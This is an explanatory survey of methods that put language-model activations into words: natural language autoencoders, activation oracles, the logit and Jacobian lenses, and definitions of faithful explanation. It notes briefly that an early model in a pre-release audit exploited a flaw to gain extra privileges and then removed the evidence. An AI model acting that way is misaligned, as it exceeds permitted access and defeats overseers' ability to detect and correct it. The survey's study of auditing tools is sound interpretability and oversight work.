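# Criteria for faithful natural-language explanations of a model's internal representations

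## Activations and the methods that put them into words

A language model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. At every step, these hold what the model has computed so far, such as what language the text is in, who seems to be writing, and which word probably comes next. A person can't see any of this by looking at the numbers. In recent years, researchers have built methods that take an activation and produce an English description of it, ranging from a few words to several paragraphs.

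Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, calls any method that turns an activation into text a *reader*. The model whose activations it reads is the *target model*, the text it produces is an *explanation*, and a single assertion in that text is a *claim*. An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces the person reading it. It is *faithful* if it is true of the activation, or of what the activation does in the model. The newer readers easily produce plausible explanations because they are language models, which write convincing English about almost anything.

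### Inside the target model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called the token's embedding. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer computes an update from the current list and the lists at earlier positions, then adds the update to the current list. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. An activation is the state of the residual stream after one layer at one token position. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba that appears in much of this research, has 28 layers, and each of its activations is a list of 3,584 numbers. A prompt of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 28,000 activations. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then samples the next token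 according to these scores.

One can also think of a list of 3,584 numbers as an arrow in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Much interpretability research relies on the observation that particular directions in this space often correspond to something a person can name.

The simplest tool that uses this is the *probe*, a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from activations. To build a probe for French, the researcher collects activations from French and English passages, labels them, and fits one weight for each number in an activation. The weighted sum of a new activation's numbers is its score for "French". Probes take almost no compute to run, but Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that each new property needs a new probe.

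Sparse autoencoders learn directions without labels. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a restricted internal code. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain that one is useful here because a model seems to represent more things than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and a single neuron takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called *features*, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of just a few, with a penalty for using too many at once. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept, entity or syntactic pattern, though the training rewards good reconstruction and not readability.

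In an *intervention*, a researcher changes an activation and observes what happens to the model's output. *Steering* is the intervention that adds a chosen direction $v$ to an activation $h$, usually scaled to the activation's own length:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common way to obtain $v$ is to run the model on two prompts that differ only in the property of interest and subtract one activation from the other. Researchers can also intervene on features. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, suppressed a feature for Texas and substituted one for California. The model answered "Sacramento".

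### From labels to oracles

The oldest way to describe a model's internals in words is to label its neurons and features. Someone reads the passages on which a neuron is most active and writes down what they have in common. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated this in 2023 for the neurons of GPT-2. They had a language model write each label, and they scored each label by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on further text. Bricken and colleagues later applied the procedure to sparse autoencoder features. Bills and colleagues warned that the score cannot distinguish a label for what the neuron responds to from a label for something that tends to occur alongside it. Such labels also describe a component across all the text it might process, so to explain a single activation, a person still has to collect the features active there and interpret them together.

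The *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, does work on a single activation, and it needs no training. It treats an activation from the middle of the model as though it had come out of the last layer:

$$\mathrm{LL}_k(h) = \mathrm{top}_k\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h)\big)$$

The lens rescales the activation with the target model's final normalisation, uses the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to score each token, and returns the $k$ highest-scoring tokens (Denamganaï uses $k = 30$). If "rabbit" appears in the list, the activation points towards that word, but the list doesn't show whether the model is planning to write it, has just read it, or is trying to avoid it.

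Two methods from 2024, SelfIE by Chen and colleagues and Patchscopes by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, use the target model itself to put its activations into words. The researcher runs the model on the original text and stores an activation, then runs the model on a second prompt that asks it to describe or repeat a placeholder word. During the second run, the researcher overwrites the model's state at the placeholder with the stored activation, and the model continues writing as if the placeholder meant whatever the activation encodes. This works some of the time. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, review these earlier methods and judge that training a model for the task is substantially more effective.

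Training a model to describe activations is difficult because nobody has a set of activations labelled with correct descriptions. In *LatentQA*, Pan and colleagues addressed this by controlling the text that produced the activations. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to play a certain character, and stored activations from the conversation. A language model that could see the instruction then wrote questions and answers about the target model's behaviour, and the researchers trained a decoder model to produce the answers from the activations. Unlike an ordinary probe, which returns a number or a single token, this decoder can answer open-ended questions in sentences.

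An *activation oracle* is the general-purpose version, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced. It usually starts as a copy of the target model. Its prompt has one placeholder token for each activation under study and names the layer that the activations came from. Early in the oracle's own computation, the residual stream $r$ at a placeholder becomes $r + \lVert r\rVert\,h/\lVert h\rVert$, so that the activation $h$ enters with the same length as what is already there. The oracle then answers the question in the prompt. Anthropic's account of the method lists three kinds of training data:

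- the LatentQA questions about instructions given to the target model;
- seven existing classification tasks recast as yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text expresses a positive sentiment;
- prediction of the text just before or just after the token where the activation was taken.

The last kind needs no labels, so it scales to any amount of text. Once trained, an oracle is easy to use. For example, the researchers tested one on a model that had learned to give hints about a secret word but never to state it. They took activations from the start of the model's turn and asked the oracle, "What is the secret word?"

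An oracle's report depends on what someone thinks to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also object that supervised readers in general can be trained only where the right answer is already known, which limits the range of training examples and leaves users hoping that the readers will generalise beyond them.

### The natural language autoencoder

The natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not need known answers. An explanation can't be marked right or wrong if nobody knows what the activation encodes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the lay account of the method, therefore describes a substitute test, which is whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same design, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had sketched a similar architecture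 in 2023.

An NLA has two trained parts, each made from a copy of the target model. The *verbalizer* turns an activation into an explanation, and the *reconstructor* turns the explanation back into an activation. The target model stays frozen. For training, the researchers collect a large set of activations from one layer while the target model processes ordinary text, and they scale every activation to length one. In most of the Claude NLAs, this layer is about two-thirds of the way through the model.

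**Inserting the activation.** The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with instructions to act as an AI researcher and describe the vector at a special token, placed between two tags, in four or five short snippets. The activation replaces that token's embedding. It is first multiplied by a constant, because the verbalizer is sensitive to its size. Making the inserted vector about as long as the 75th-percentile activation at its source layer works reasonably well, though this is far longer than a typical embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that the extra length keeps the vector largely unchanged through the early layers, until it reaches layers whose weights can process it, but they have not studied the mechanism carefully. The verbalizer then writes its explanation one token at a time, with a limit somewhat under 500 tokens.

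The reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the explanation, is a copy of the target model cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the explanation inside a short prompt, and the reconstruction is computed from its state at the last token of that prompt. That state comes from reading a description rather than the original text, and Šekrst and Geld explain that it lies in a different region of the same space from the original activation. A learned affine map (multiply by a fixed matrix, add a fixed vector) carries it over to the original activation's region.

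Unmodified copies of the target model do badly as both verbalizer and reconstructor. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given a mid-layer activation in place of a word. Both parts therefore begin with a warm start, which is supervised training on summaries written by another model. For the Claude NLAs, the researchers cut passages off at random points, stored the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features of the passage that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One passage, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, broke off in the middle of the title "Annals of the Joseon Dynasty". Claude's summary mentioned the formal chronicle style, the cabinet meeting about to be described, and finally the need to complete the name. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor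 learns to produce the activation from the summary.

In this procedure, Claude sees the text but never the activation, so it has to guess. The researchers say the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" by asking what the model must be thinking about. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with topic headings persists through all the later training.

**Reinforcement learning.** In the last phase the summaries drop out. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets out the loop: the verbalizer writes several candidate explanations for each activation, the reconstructor attempts a reconstruction from each, and candidates that lead to better reconstructions earn more reward. The two parts jointly minimise one loss,

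$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\Big[\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $h$ is an activation, $\mathrm{AV}$ the verbalizer, $z$ an explanation sampled from it, and $\mathrm{AR}$ the reconstructor. In words, the loss is the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction.

The reconstructor learns from this loss by plain regression, with the explanation as input and the true activation as target. The verbalizer's output is a string of sampled words, and no gradient passes back through them, so it is trained with the negative squared distance as a reward, $r = -\lVert h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$. For the open models, an algorithm called GRPO compares candidate explanations of the same activation and makes the better ones more probable. The baseline recipe for the open model Qwen3-8B in *Evaluating and Improving Natural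 Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses eight candidates per activation and 500 rounds of training.

When the reconstruction also has length one, the squared distance equals $2(1-\cos)$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the reward depends only on direction. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward as 0 for a perfect reconstruction, −2 for a vector at right angles, and −4 for one pointing the opposite way.

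**The penalty for drift.** Nothing in the loss requires the explanation to be readable, or to have any connection in meaning with the activation. A string of gibberish that the reconstructor had learned to decode would score just as well, and in early runs without the warm start some verbalizers did slide into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore add a second term to the verbalizer's objective, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token with those it gave after the warm start. In simplified form, the verbalizer maximises

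$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\,] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{AV}\,\Vert\,\mathrm{AV}_{\text{warm}}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{AV}_{\text{warm}}$ is the verbalizer as it stood after the warm start and $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. The penalty holds the verbalizer near the way it wrote at the outset, which was Claude's way of writing summaries. English is thus something that the starting point and the penalty supply. The reconstruction test does not ask for it.

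In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and an NLA produced an explanation of the activation at the line break in five short paragraphs. The explanation described playful verse leading to a punchline, with an expected rhyme involving a rabbit, which the line does not mention. It also quoted phrases that do not appear in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket".

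The standard NLA takes as input the activation from one layer at one position. Bazzani and Mossing have built variants whose verbalizer receives either activations from 28 layers at once or a weighted combination of the activations at earlier positions. The reconstructor still has to recover only the layer 24 activation.

### Fraction of variance explained

The usual measure of an NLA's success is the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE. It compares the loss with the error of a lazy competitor that ignores its input and always returns the average activation $\bar h$:

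$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Suppose the activations' average squared distance from their mean is 0.80. A reconstructor that always returned the mean would have a loss of 0.80 and an FVE of 0. If the NLA has a loss of 0.52 after its warm start, its FVE is 1 − 0.52/0.80 = 0.35. If further training lowers the loss to 0.24, the FVE rises to 0.70. For reconstructions of length one, a loss of 0.24 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.88 with the originals. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1, and the FVE is negative if the loss is higher than it would be for always returning the mean.

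These invented figures are close to real ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of around 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 for their finished NLAs, and the FVE grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen high-end GPUs. The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B reads the output of the twentieth of that model's 28 layers, and its Hugging Face model card, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, reports an FVE of 0.752 on the NLA's training data. The warm-start figure varies more than the published range suggests. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an independent retraining on the same model, with a fifth of the documents, that reached 0.61 after the warm start and finished at 0.70.

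FVE is a ratio of squared distances between vectors. It is calculated without checking any claims, so an FVE of 0.70 does not mean that 70 percent of the claims are true.

### Use in audits

Explanations of this kind already inform decisions about which models to release. Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing described such use as common, though their examples all come from Anthropic. In one example, an early version of Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to give itself extra privileges and then removed the evidence. The NLA's explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection.

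An NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so explaining every position is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors instead choose which positions to explain. They can catch a misquoted prompt by comparing the explanation with the prompt. But they have no similar text for checking a claim about why the model deleted its traces, so if they act on that claim, they are relying on the explanation being faithful.

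## What an explanation can be faithful to

### Faithful and plausible

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations is older than any of these readers. It comes from research on explaining a language model's predictions, where the explanation might be a set of highlighted words or a written justification. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since the judge would act on reasons the model never used.

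Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility with two extreme cases. A copy of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince nobody. Asking people which words matter when they make the same prediction, then presenting their answers as the model's reasons, would produce a perfectly plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the model. An implausible explanation can still be faithful. For example, an explanation that a sentiment classifier relies on "the" and "a" may be wrong, or the classifier may really have learned to rely on those words.

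Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need one. People also cannot infer faithfulness from an explanation's usefulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to distrust the model and make better decisions, even though every highlight misstates what the model relied on.

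The 2020 definition is still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, repeats it but adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary between tasks and models.

### Four kinds of claim

The definition also assumes there is a decision to explain, but an activation may hold information that no decision depends on. Lyu and colleagues distinguish what a model encodes from what it uses, and cite experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which language models encoded tense and number even though neither mattered to the task. It would be false to say that such a model relies on tense, even though the model encodes it.

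Jacovi and Goldberg themselves soon called the definition "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). Their test case is a system with two parts, a selector that picks words from a text and a classifier that labels the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the classifier provably received no other input. But the selector could determine the answer itself and encode it in the positions of the words it picks. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore trained another network to predict the system's decision from those positions alone. On film reviews, it was 69 percent accurate for one system, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This doesn't prove that the classifier used the positions, but the definition doesn't rule that out.

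They then list eight ways a person might interpret the same highlight. For example, a person might think the highlighted words support the decision, were sufficient for it, or include everything that informed it. They trace much of the trouble to a human habit of explaining behaviour by intentions as well as causes, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People apply this habit to models, which may have no such intentions.

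The couplet from the previous section invites the same habit. The NLA's explanation at the line break after "grab it" describes a text "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit", but the word "plan" does not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that such explanations suggest a plan to end on "rabbit". In its announcement, Anthropic writes that they show one. Spelled out in full, the reading contains four claims:

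| Kind of claim | In the couplet | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| About the input text | The text is light verse | The prompt |
| About content | The activation holds "rabbit" | The activation |
| About an aim | The model plans to end on "rabbit" | Cases where the word stays the same and the aim differs |
| About an effect | This plan produces the ending | Interventions on the state |

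Each can fail while the rest hold, with one qualification about plans.

If the line opened a grim ballad about a famine, the claim about the text would be false, but the model could still represent "rabbit", plan to use it, and end on it because of that plan. The real explanation also contains false claims about the text. It invents quotations and gives the last word as "rabbit". Yet steering with an edited version of it changed the rhyme about half the time.

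The claim about content is false if the model holds "rabbit" somewhere other than in this activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the plan may matter most at a different layer or be spread over several tokens. The plan and its effect would then be real, but the explanation would have put them in the wrong place. The claim about the aim could still be true, but only if it concerns the model as a whole. If it means that this particular activation contains a plan for "rabbit", it cannot be true unless the claim about content is also true.

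Suppose instead that the activation holds "rabbit" only because carrots suggest rabbits and "grab it" sounds like "rabbit". Later layers could use that activation to end the line on "rabbit" without any plan. The claim about the aim would then be false. The claim about the effect would also be false as worded, because it mentions a plan, but it would still be true that this state produces the ending.

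Finally, the model may form a plan at the line break and then not use it. When it has written "His hunger was like a starving", the carrot and the rhyme are still in its context, so it can work out "rabbit" again without the plan. Deleting the plan would change nothing, so the claim about the effect would be false, though the other three would be true.

Even with measurements, it is easy to conclude wrongly that a representation's content causes its effect. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions reporting that an expert had chosen a certain wrong option. This made three models pick that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then asked whether a model uses the cue again when it later explains its answer. In one model, a direction in the activations recovered the cue almost perfectly (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is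 perfect), and intervening along it had a larger effect than intervening along a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels, which carried no information about the named option, reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the cue named. Similarly, if an intervention at the couplet's line break spoils the rhyme, that shows the state there affects the rhyme, but a further control is needed to show that it does so because it represents "rabbit".

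### Three recent definitions

Recent papers on activation readers each pick out different claims from the table. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, judges one claim at a time and calls it faithful if it is true of the activation and also grounded in it. To test grounding, Dingeto flips the claim to a false alternative, passes both versions of the explanation through the reconstructor, and checks whether the flip makes the reconstruction worse by more than a threshold $\tau$:

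$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c}) > \tau$$

Here $z$ is the explanation, $z_{\neg c}$ is the same text with claim $c$ flipped, and $\tilde r$ is the quality of the reconstruction, from 0 at chance to 1 for a perfect match. Requiring both conditions guards against lucky guesses. For example, a verbalizer might write "light verse" by default and be right about the prompt, even though the activation contained no information about genre.

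Dingeto explicitly excludes whether an explanation describes the model's downstream computation, so the definition doesn't cover claims about effects. The word "true" is also somewhat imprecise. The audits check claims against the source text, which can't establish whether a claim about "rabbit" is true, because the prompt doesn't mention a rabbit.

Šekrst and Geld define an explanation as faithful when the role it assigns to a state is the role the state plays in producing the output. They distinguish clauses that identify a state from clauses that characterise it. In their example, an explanation describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second characterises it. An intervention can test the characterisation by changing the state and observing the output. Their definition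 fits the couplet's plan and its effect well, but it fits the bare claim that the activation holds "rabbit" less well, because that claim assigns no role. They also offer a looser definition, on which an explanation is faithful if its claims about the activation are true. This would also cover claims about content.

Denamganaï sorts truths by what would settle them: the transcript, the activation, or the whole forward pass (one run of the model, including its weights, its input and everything it computes). Write $\pi$ for a forward pass and $A^{\text{proc}}(\pi)$ for the set of claims true of it. The claims that an activation $h$ settles are then

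$$A_h(h) = \bigcap\,\{A^{\text{proc}}(\pi') : \pi' \text{ produces } h\}$$

An activation settles a claim if the claim is true of every forward pass that would have produced the same activation. This standard is demanding because an activation need not encode every detail of its input, so it may not settle that the text is light verse. It also may not settle the claim about the effect, because the next layer also uses activations at earlier positions, as Denamganaï points out, so two runs could share the activation at the line break and still end on different words. In Denamganaï's view, the claims that matter most for oversight are about what the model computes, plans or intends, where the activation settles something that the transcript does not.

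The three approaches give different answers in the following case. Suppose the explanation attributes the ending to a plan for "rabbit". The activation does hold "rabbit", but nothing later uses it, and the model computes the rhyme from scratch at the last word. Under Dingeto's definition, the claim that the activation holds "rabbit" can be faithful, but the definition doesn't cover the claim about the ending. Under Šekrst and Geld's definition, the explanation is unfaithful. Under Denamganaï's standard, neither the transcript nor this one activation is necessarily enough to establish what caused the ending.

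None of these definitions is wrong, but calling an NLA "faithful" is close to meaningless without specifying the kind of claim. The broad sense from the previous section, which covers both the activation and its role in the model, works as long as each claim is checked against whichever of the two it describes. A correct remark about the prompt is then faithful to the activation only if the activation carries that information.

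### The unit and the degree

Researchers have often treated faithfulness as a property of whole methods. Jacovi and Goldberg's first paper describes how researchers repeatedly find a counter-example to a method and declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail this way, since an explanation simplifies the model and must depart from it on some inputs. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, even a single input.

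Even a single NLA explanation is too large a unit to judge as faithful or unfaithful. The couplet's explanation misstates the last word of the prompt but may still be right about the coming rhyme. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores explanations separately for how much information can be recovered from them, how well the context supports their claims, and how well they are written. In its experiments, standard NLA training made explanations more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also increased unsupported details and writing defects. A single faithfulness score could have risen or fallen depending on how it weighted these changes.

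An explanation's truth is best judged claim by claim. A method's accuracy still helps readers decide whether to trust an unchecked claim, but accuracy on one kind of claim may not carry over to another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured false claims about the input text and state that their results do not cover claims about the model's cognition.

A single claim is usually just true or false, but faithfulness can still come in degrees, because an explanation can contain more or fewer true claims and a method can be right more or less often. For claims about a state's role, Šekrst and Geld suggest a finer scale, which scores a claim in proportion to the correct predictions it makes about interventions. For example, "The model plans to end on 'rabbit'" might predict that removing the state changes the last word, that substituting "mouse" produces "mouse", and that the words leading up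 to the rhyme change to fit. If only the last prediction fails, the explanation is right that the state affects the last word, but the state is less than a full plan.

Counting true claims also rewards vagueness. "The model is processing text" is Denamganaï's example of a claim that is true of every activation and worth nothing. Denamganaï measures a claim's informativeness as

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

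where $\mu(c)$ is the share of activations that the claim is true of. With logarithms to base 2, a claim that is true of everything scores 0, one that is true of an eighth of activations scores 3, and one that is true of one in 1,024 scores 10. The scores of independent claims add up. An explanation that stops at "light verse" is less likely to be wrong than one that goes on to "rabbit", and it is less use to an auditor.

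### Omission and falsehood

An explanation of the couplet that mentions light verse and "rabbit" but no plan may be incomplete even if every claim in it is true. Completeness requires an explanation to cover every relevant factor. Lyu and colleagues list it as a principle separate from faithfulness, though they note that some researchers consider it necessary for faithfulness.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a popular test of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, confuses the two. Researchers put a hint in the prompt, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and call the reasoning unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava tested three small models, and at least 80 percent of cases failed in every setting.

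They then sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance rose to nearly 0.9 at sixteen responses for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. When the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares beside an answer, extra responses barely raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign of incompleteness, because more samples would not help if the reasoning were truly unfaithful. That is plausible for the professor's opinion, but one mention in sixteen responses shows only that the model can report the hint. The other fifteen may still misdescribe how it reached its answer.

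When a verbalizer leaves something out, the activation may never have held it, or the verbalizer may have failed to convey it. Dingeto calls the first a storage gap and the second a readout gap. In one set of synthetic texts, probes decoded certain facts from the activations 55 to 72 percent of the time, but verbalizers stated them correctly only 15 to 26 percent of the time. These verbalizers confidently gave a value for every fact, so when they failed to read one, they made a false claim instead of omitting it.

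An omission does the most harm when people assume that the explanation is complete. Jacovi and Goldberg list eight claims, one of which is that the highlighted words include all the information behind a decision. Šekrst and Geld worry about a regulator who treats the absence of an incriminating explanation as exoneration. An NLA's explanation could omit a plan that the model represents at another layer or token, even if every claim in the explanation were true.

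## Whether the content can be put into language

When an explanation omits something that the target model represents, the cause may be the language, the model or the reader. English may have no word or sentence that matches the content. The model may use the content without making it available for speech. Or English may have an adequate wording that this particular reader fails to produce.

A model continuing a text whose lines are all about the same width has to track how many characters are already in the current line to break it in the right place. English can express this count ("46 characters so far"), but the model may hold it in a form that it can't report. Even if the model could report the count, a badly trained reader might miss it. Better training can fix the reader, but it wouldn't help if the content couldn't be put into words.

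### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method for finding content that a model could put into words. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started from the logit lens, which works poorly in earlier layers because it ignores how the remaining layers change the model's representations. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for that change before it reads the activation.

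Suppose one makes a small change to the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activation at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. If the change is small enough, its effect is almost linear, so a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes it. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final activation moves as one number in the original activation changes. Gurnee and colleagues compute these matrices on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each and average them over passages and positions:

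$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\,t\le t'}\; \frac{\partial\, h^{(p)}_{L,t'}}{\partial\, h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $p$ is a passage and $L$ is the final layer. This gives one matrix per layer, which the researchers compute once and then reuse. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the model's usual last steps:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

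Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The softmax turns the token scores into probabilities, and the most probable tokens serve as the description. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is one token's J-lens vector, the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token now or later.

Averaging over contexts separates what the model could output from what it is about to output. For example, Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". On that prompt alone, pushing the activation towards "spider" would mostly affect which number comes next. In a story about a cellar or an article about venom, the same push would affect other words. In all these contexts, though, it makes "spider" more likely to appear at some point. The average keeps this shared effect, while effects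 specific to one context mostly cancel out. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method". They are neuroscientists who study which mental content people can report, and Anthropic invited them to comment on the work.

The tuned lens, an older method, shows what goes wrong without this separation. For each layer, it learns the translation that best predicts the model's final output. On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars and then give its colour, the tuned lens returned "red" from about 38 percent of the way through the model. The J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red". *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, reports a similar test with a prompt about spiders on Gemma-3-4B, an open model with 34 layers. "Spiders" topped the J-lens list at layers 22 to 24, whereas "spider"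 appeared in the logit lens only after layer 26.

### The J-space

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in an activation, since the vocabulary is so large. Combinations of them can therefore produce essentially any activation, usually in many different ways, so it means little to say that an activation is a combination of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues instead allow only a few vectors at a time, with no negative weights. The activations that one can build under this restriction form the *J-space*:

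$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{\sum_{i\in S} a_i v_i \;:\; |S|\le k,\; a_i\ge 0\Big\}$$

Here $v_i$ is the J-lens vector of token $i$, $S$ is the set of tokens in use, and $k$ is the maximum size of $S$, usually no more than 25. Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear space, because the sum of two points that each need 25 vectors may need 50. The J-space component of an activation is the point in the J-space nearest to it, and the remainder is the rest of the activation.

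The limit of 25 comes from a measurement in which the researchers added J-lens vectors to the reconstruction of an activation until the next one helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median number was about 25. Those vectors explained at most 10 percent of the variance among activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions explained.

Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 ideas. Dehaene and Naccache point out that the method may inflate the number, since several tokens can describe one object. Gurnee and colleagues found that after a model had read only the word "shark", the J-lens listed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When they gave the model a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at any time, and only one or two in any single layer.

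### What the model can report

To test whether a model's reports draw on the J-space, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the answer, the J-lens showed "Soccer", and the model said "Soccer". They then ran the prompt again and exchanged the activation's coordinates along two J-lens vectors, one for "Soccer" and one for "Rugby". With $V$ holding the two vectors as columns and $V^{\dagger}$ its pseudoinverse, the swap is

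$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h \;\rightarrow\; h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

where $c$ holds the two coordinates and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Everything perpendicular to the two vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model said "Rugby".

This shows that J-lens vectors can change a report, but other directions that represent the same concept might do so equally well. The researchers therefore obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a "Tell me about" prompt for the concept and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into its J-space component and the remainder, then repeated the swaps with each part. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance. If the whole vector has length 1, this component is about 0.25 long and the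 remainder about 0.97, so the researchers rescaled both to the same length before comparing them.

| What the researchers swapped | Swaps that put the new item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% |

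The last row tests an indirect route, in which later layers could compute the concept from the remainder and write it back into the J-space, where the model could report it. When the researchers blocked this route by holding the relevant coordinates at their original values, the remainder had no effect.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the model that they might have injected a thought into its activations and asked it to name the thought. While the model read the question, they added the J-lens vector for "lightning". The model reported lightning at the point in its answer where it had to name the thought, but the injection didn't make it say "lightning" earlier. The averaging is meant to capture this distinction between making a word available to report and making the model say it immediately. Across 100 concepts, the model named the injected one in most trials. J-space components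 worked nearly as well as the J-lens vectors, while remainders rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength.

Some of this is true by construction. The lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words, so we would expect them to affect its reports. The comparison with the remainder is better evidence, particularly the result with the coordinates held fixed. But it only shows that the remainder doesn't drive these one-word reports. The remainder could still hold plenty of content that a person, or another reader, could describe.

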